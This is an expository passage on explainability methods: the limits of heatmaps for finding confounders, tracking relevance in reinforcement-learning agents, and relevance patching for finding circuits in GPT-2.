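Adebayo and colleagues are right that heatmaps work best when people already know what to look for, as they did with the black border in the test of Concept Relevance Propagation. But the horse study shows that heatmaps can also reveal a fault that nobody suspected. Its researchers had advantages over a clinician, because the watermark was legible and irrelevant to horses, they had a second model for comparison, and they could edit the photographs.

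The researchers also had many heatmaps. If a confounder appears in a fifth of a class's images, someone who looks at ten at random has an 89 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in one image in a hundred, the chance is less than 10 per cent, and it takes about 300 images to reach 95 per cent. Even then the person has to notice it, and the researchers did not notice the padding around the aeroplanes. Sorting thousands of heatmaps automatically partly solves both problems, but it does not help a clinician with one patient.

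The strength of the confounder matters too. Anders and colleagues point out that natural confounders almost always appear alongside genuine evidence for the class, so their influence is relatively weak and they are hard to detect. Adebayo and colleagues used artificial confounders that could change the network's answer more than 85 per cent of the time, which should have made them easier to find than many real faults.

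An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a watermark may not need a heatmap. They can paste the watermark onto other images and count how many of the model's answers change. This test is quick and measures the effect directly, without an attribution method. Heatmaps are therefore most valuable for suggesting which feature to test, but the evidence that they work is weakest for this use. A developer can accept a few false leads if each test takes a minute, but a clinician who cannot run the test has to treat an unconfirmed lead as a finding.

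The same test works on inputs that people cannot read. Vielhaben and colleagues showed this by adding their planted noise to recordings of other digits. The fault they reported in the network for heart traces needs a similar test.

### Tracking what agents rely on

Sometimes software adds up the relevance scores and nobody looks at a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a network that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks with a paddle. They divided each object's share of the total relevance by its share of the screen. A ball that covers 1 per cent of the screen and receives 10 per cent of the relevance scores 10.

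During training, the ball's score rose first, followed by the paddle's. After about 50 of 200 rounds, relevance began to move to the edges of the wall, where good players dig a tunnel so that the ball can bounce behind the bricks. Gradient maps did not show this change.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea into a way of comparing agents, which are models that learn to act by trial and reward. They use "attention" to mean the share of an agent's relevance that falls on an object, which is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer. In Breakout, they compared four learning algorithms. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN had about 60 per cent of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with A2C and PPO.

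They then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the others played almost as well as before. Changing the score display or the surrounding wall, which had received little relevance, did not measurably affect any agent's play. Before the change, QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so a developer could not have found its weakness from the game score alone. A developer could use this result to choose an algorithm or to vary the colours during training.

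The method also works on inputs other than pictures. In another experiment, a simulated arm had to press a coloured button, using images and readings of its own joints and muscles. Few people could interpret a heatmap over those readings, but Beylier and colleagues could compare the senses by adding up the relevance for each. The agents relied more on their joints and muscles than on vision, possibly because the buttons never moved and the arm could learn their positions. When the researchers trained new agents with moving buttons, relevance on the buttons increased. This fits the explanation, but the new agents scored far lower, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so it is unclear how well they used what they saw.

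Someone still has to decide which objects or senses to measure, and a confounder outside those categories would go unnoticed. Beylier and colleagues cite an earlier finding that researchers had experimentally tested only 7 per cent of their claims about agents' saliency maps. Beylier and colleagues' own comparisons are more convincing than most because they changed the game and measured what the agents did. They also repeated the main analyses with other attribution methods.

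### Finding circuits in language models

Researchers also use relevance scores to find circuits, which are groups of model components that together produce a behaviour. The most direct way to find a circuit is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's value from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. Each component needs a separate run, which is slow for a large model.

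Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing each component's value, for all components at once, by multiplying the change in value by the gradient. *RelP*, short for relevance patching (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient with a factor from LRP. Suppose a component has the value 3 and contributes its square, 9, to the output. Replacing the value with 0 would lower the output by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, which gives an estimate of 18. LRP uses the ratio of output to input, 9/3 = 3, which gives the correct answer of 9. If the replacement value is 1, the output falls by 8. The gradient then gives 12 and LRP gives 6, which is closer but not exact.

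On one type of layer in the language model GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true patching effects was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. To be useful here, the scores only have to predict the result of a patching experiment. Researchers can then run that experiment on the highest-scored components without yet knowing what they represent.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives attribution a similarly limited role. Barez and colleagues consider it helpful for debugging, initial audits and triage (deciding what to examine first), but insufficient on its own to explain a model's internal computation. For example, a heatmap can show that a word influenced an answer, but not what the model did with the word. It also cannot establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability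 or hidden aim.

This is expert judgement, not the result of a new trial, and many of the survey's authors work on methods that compete with attribution. They acknowledge that analysing internal mechanisms is slow and expensive, that the explanations are often incomplete, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. A developer who only wants to know whether a watermark changes the answer can skip this analysis, remove the watermark and run the model again.
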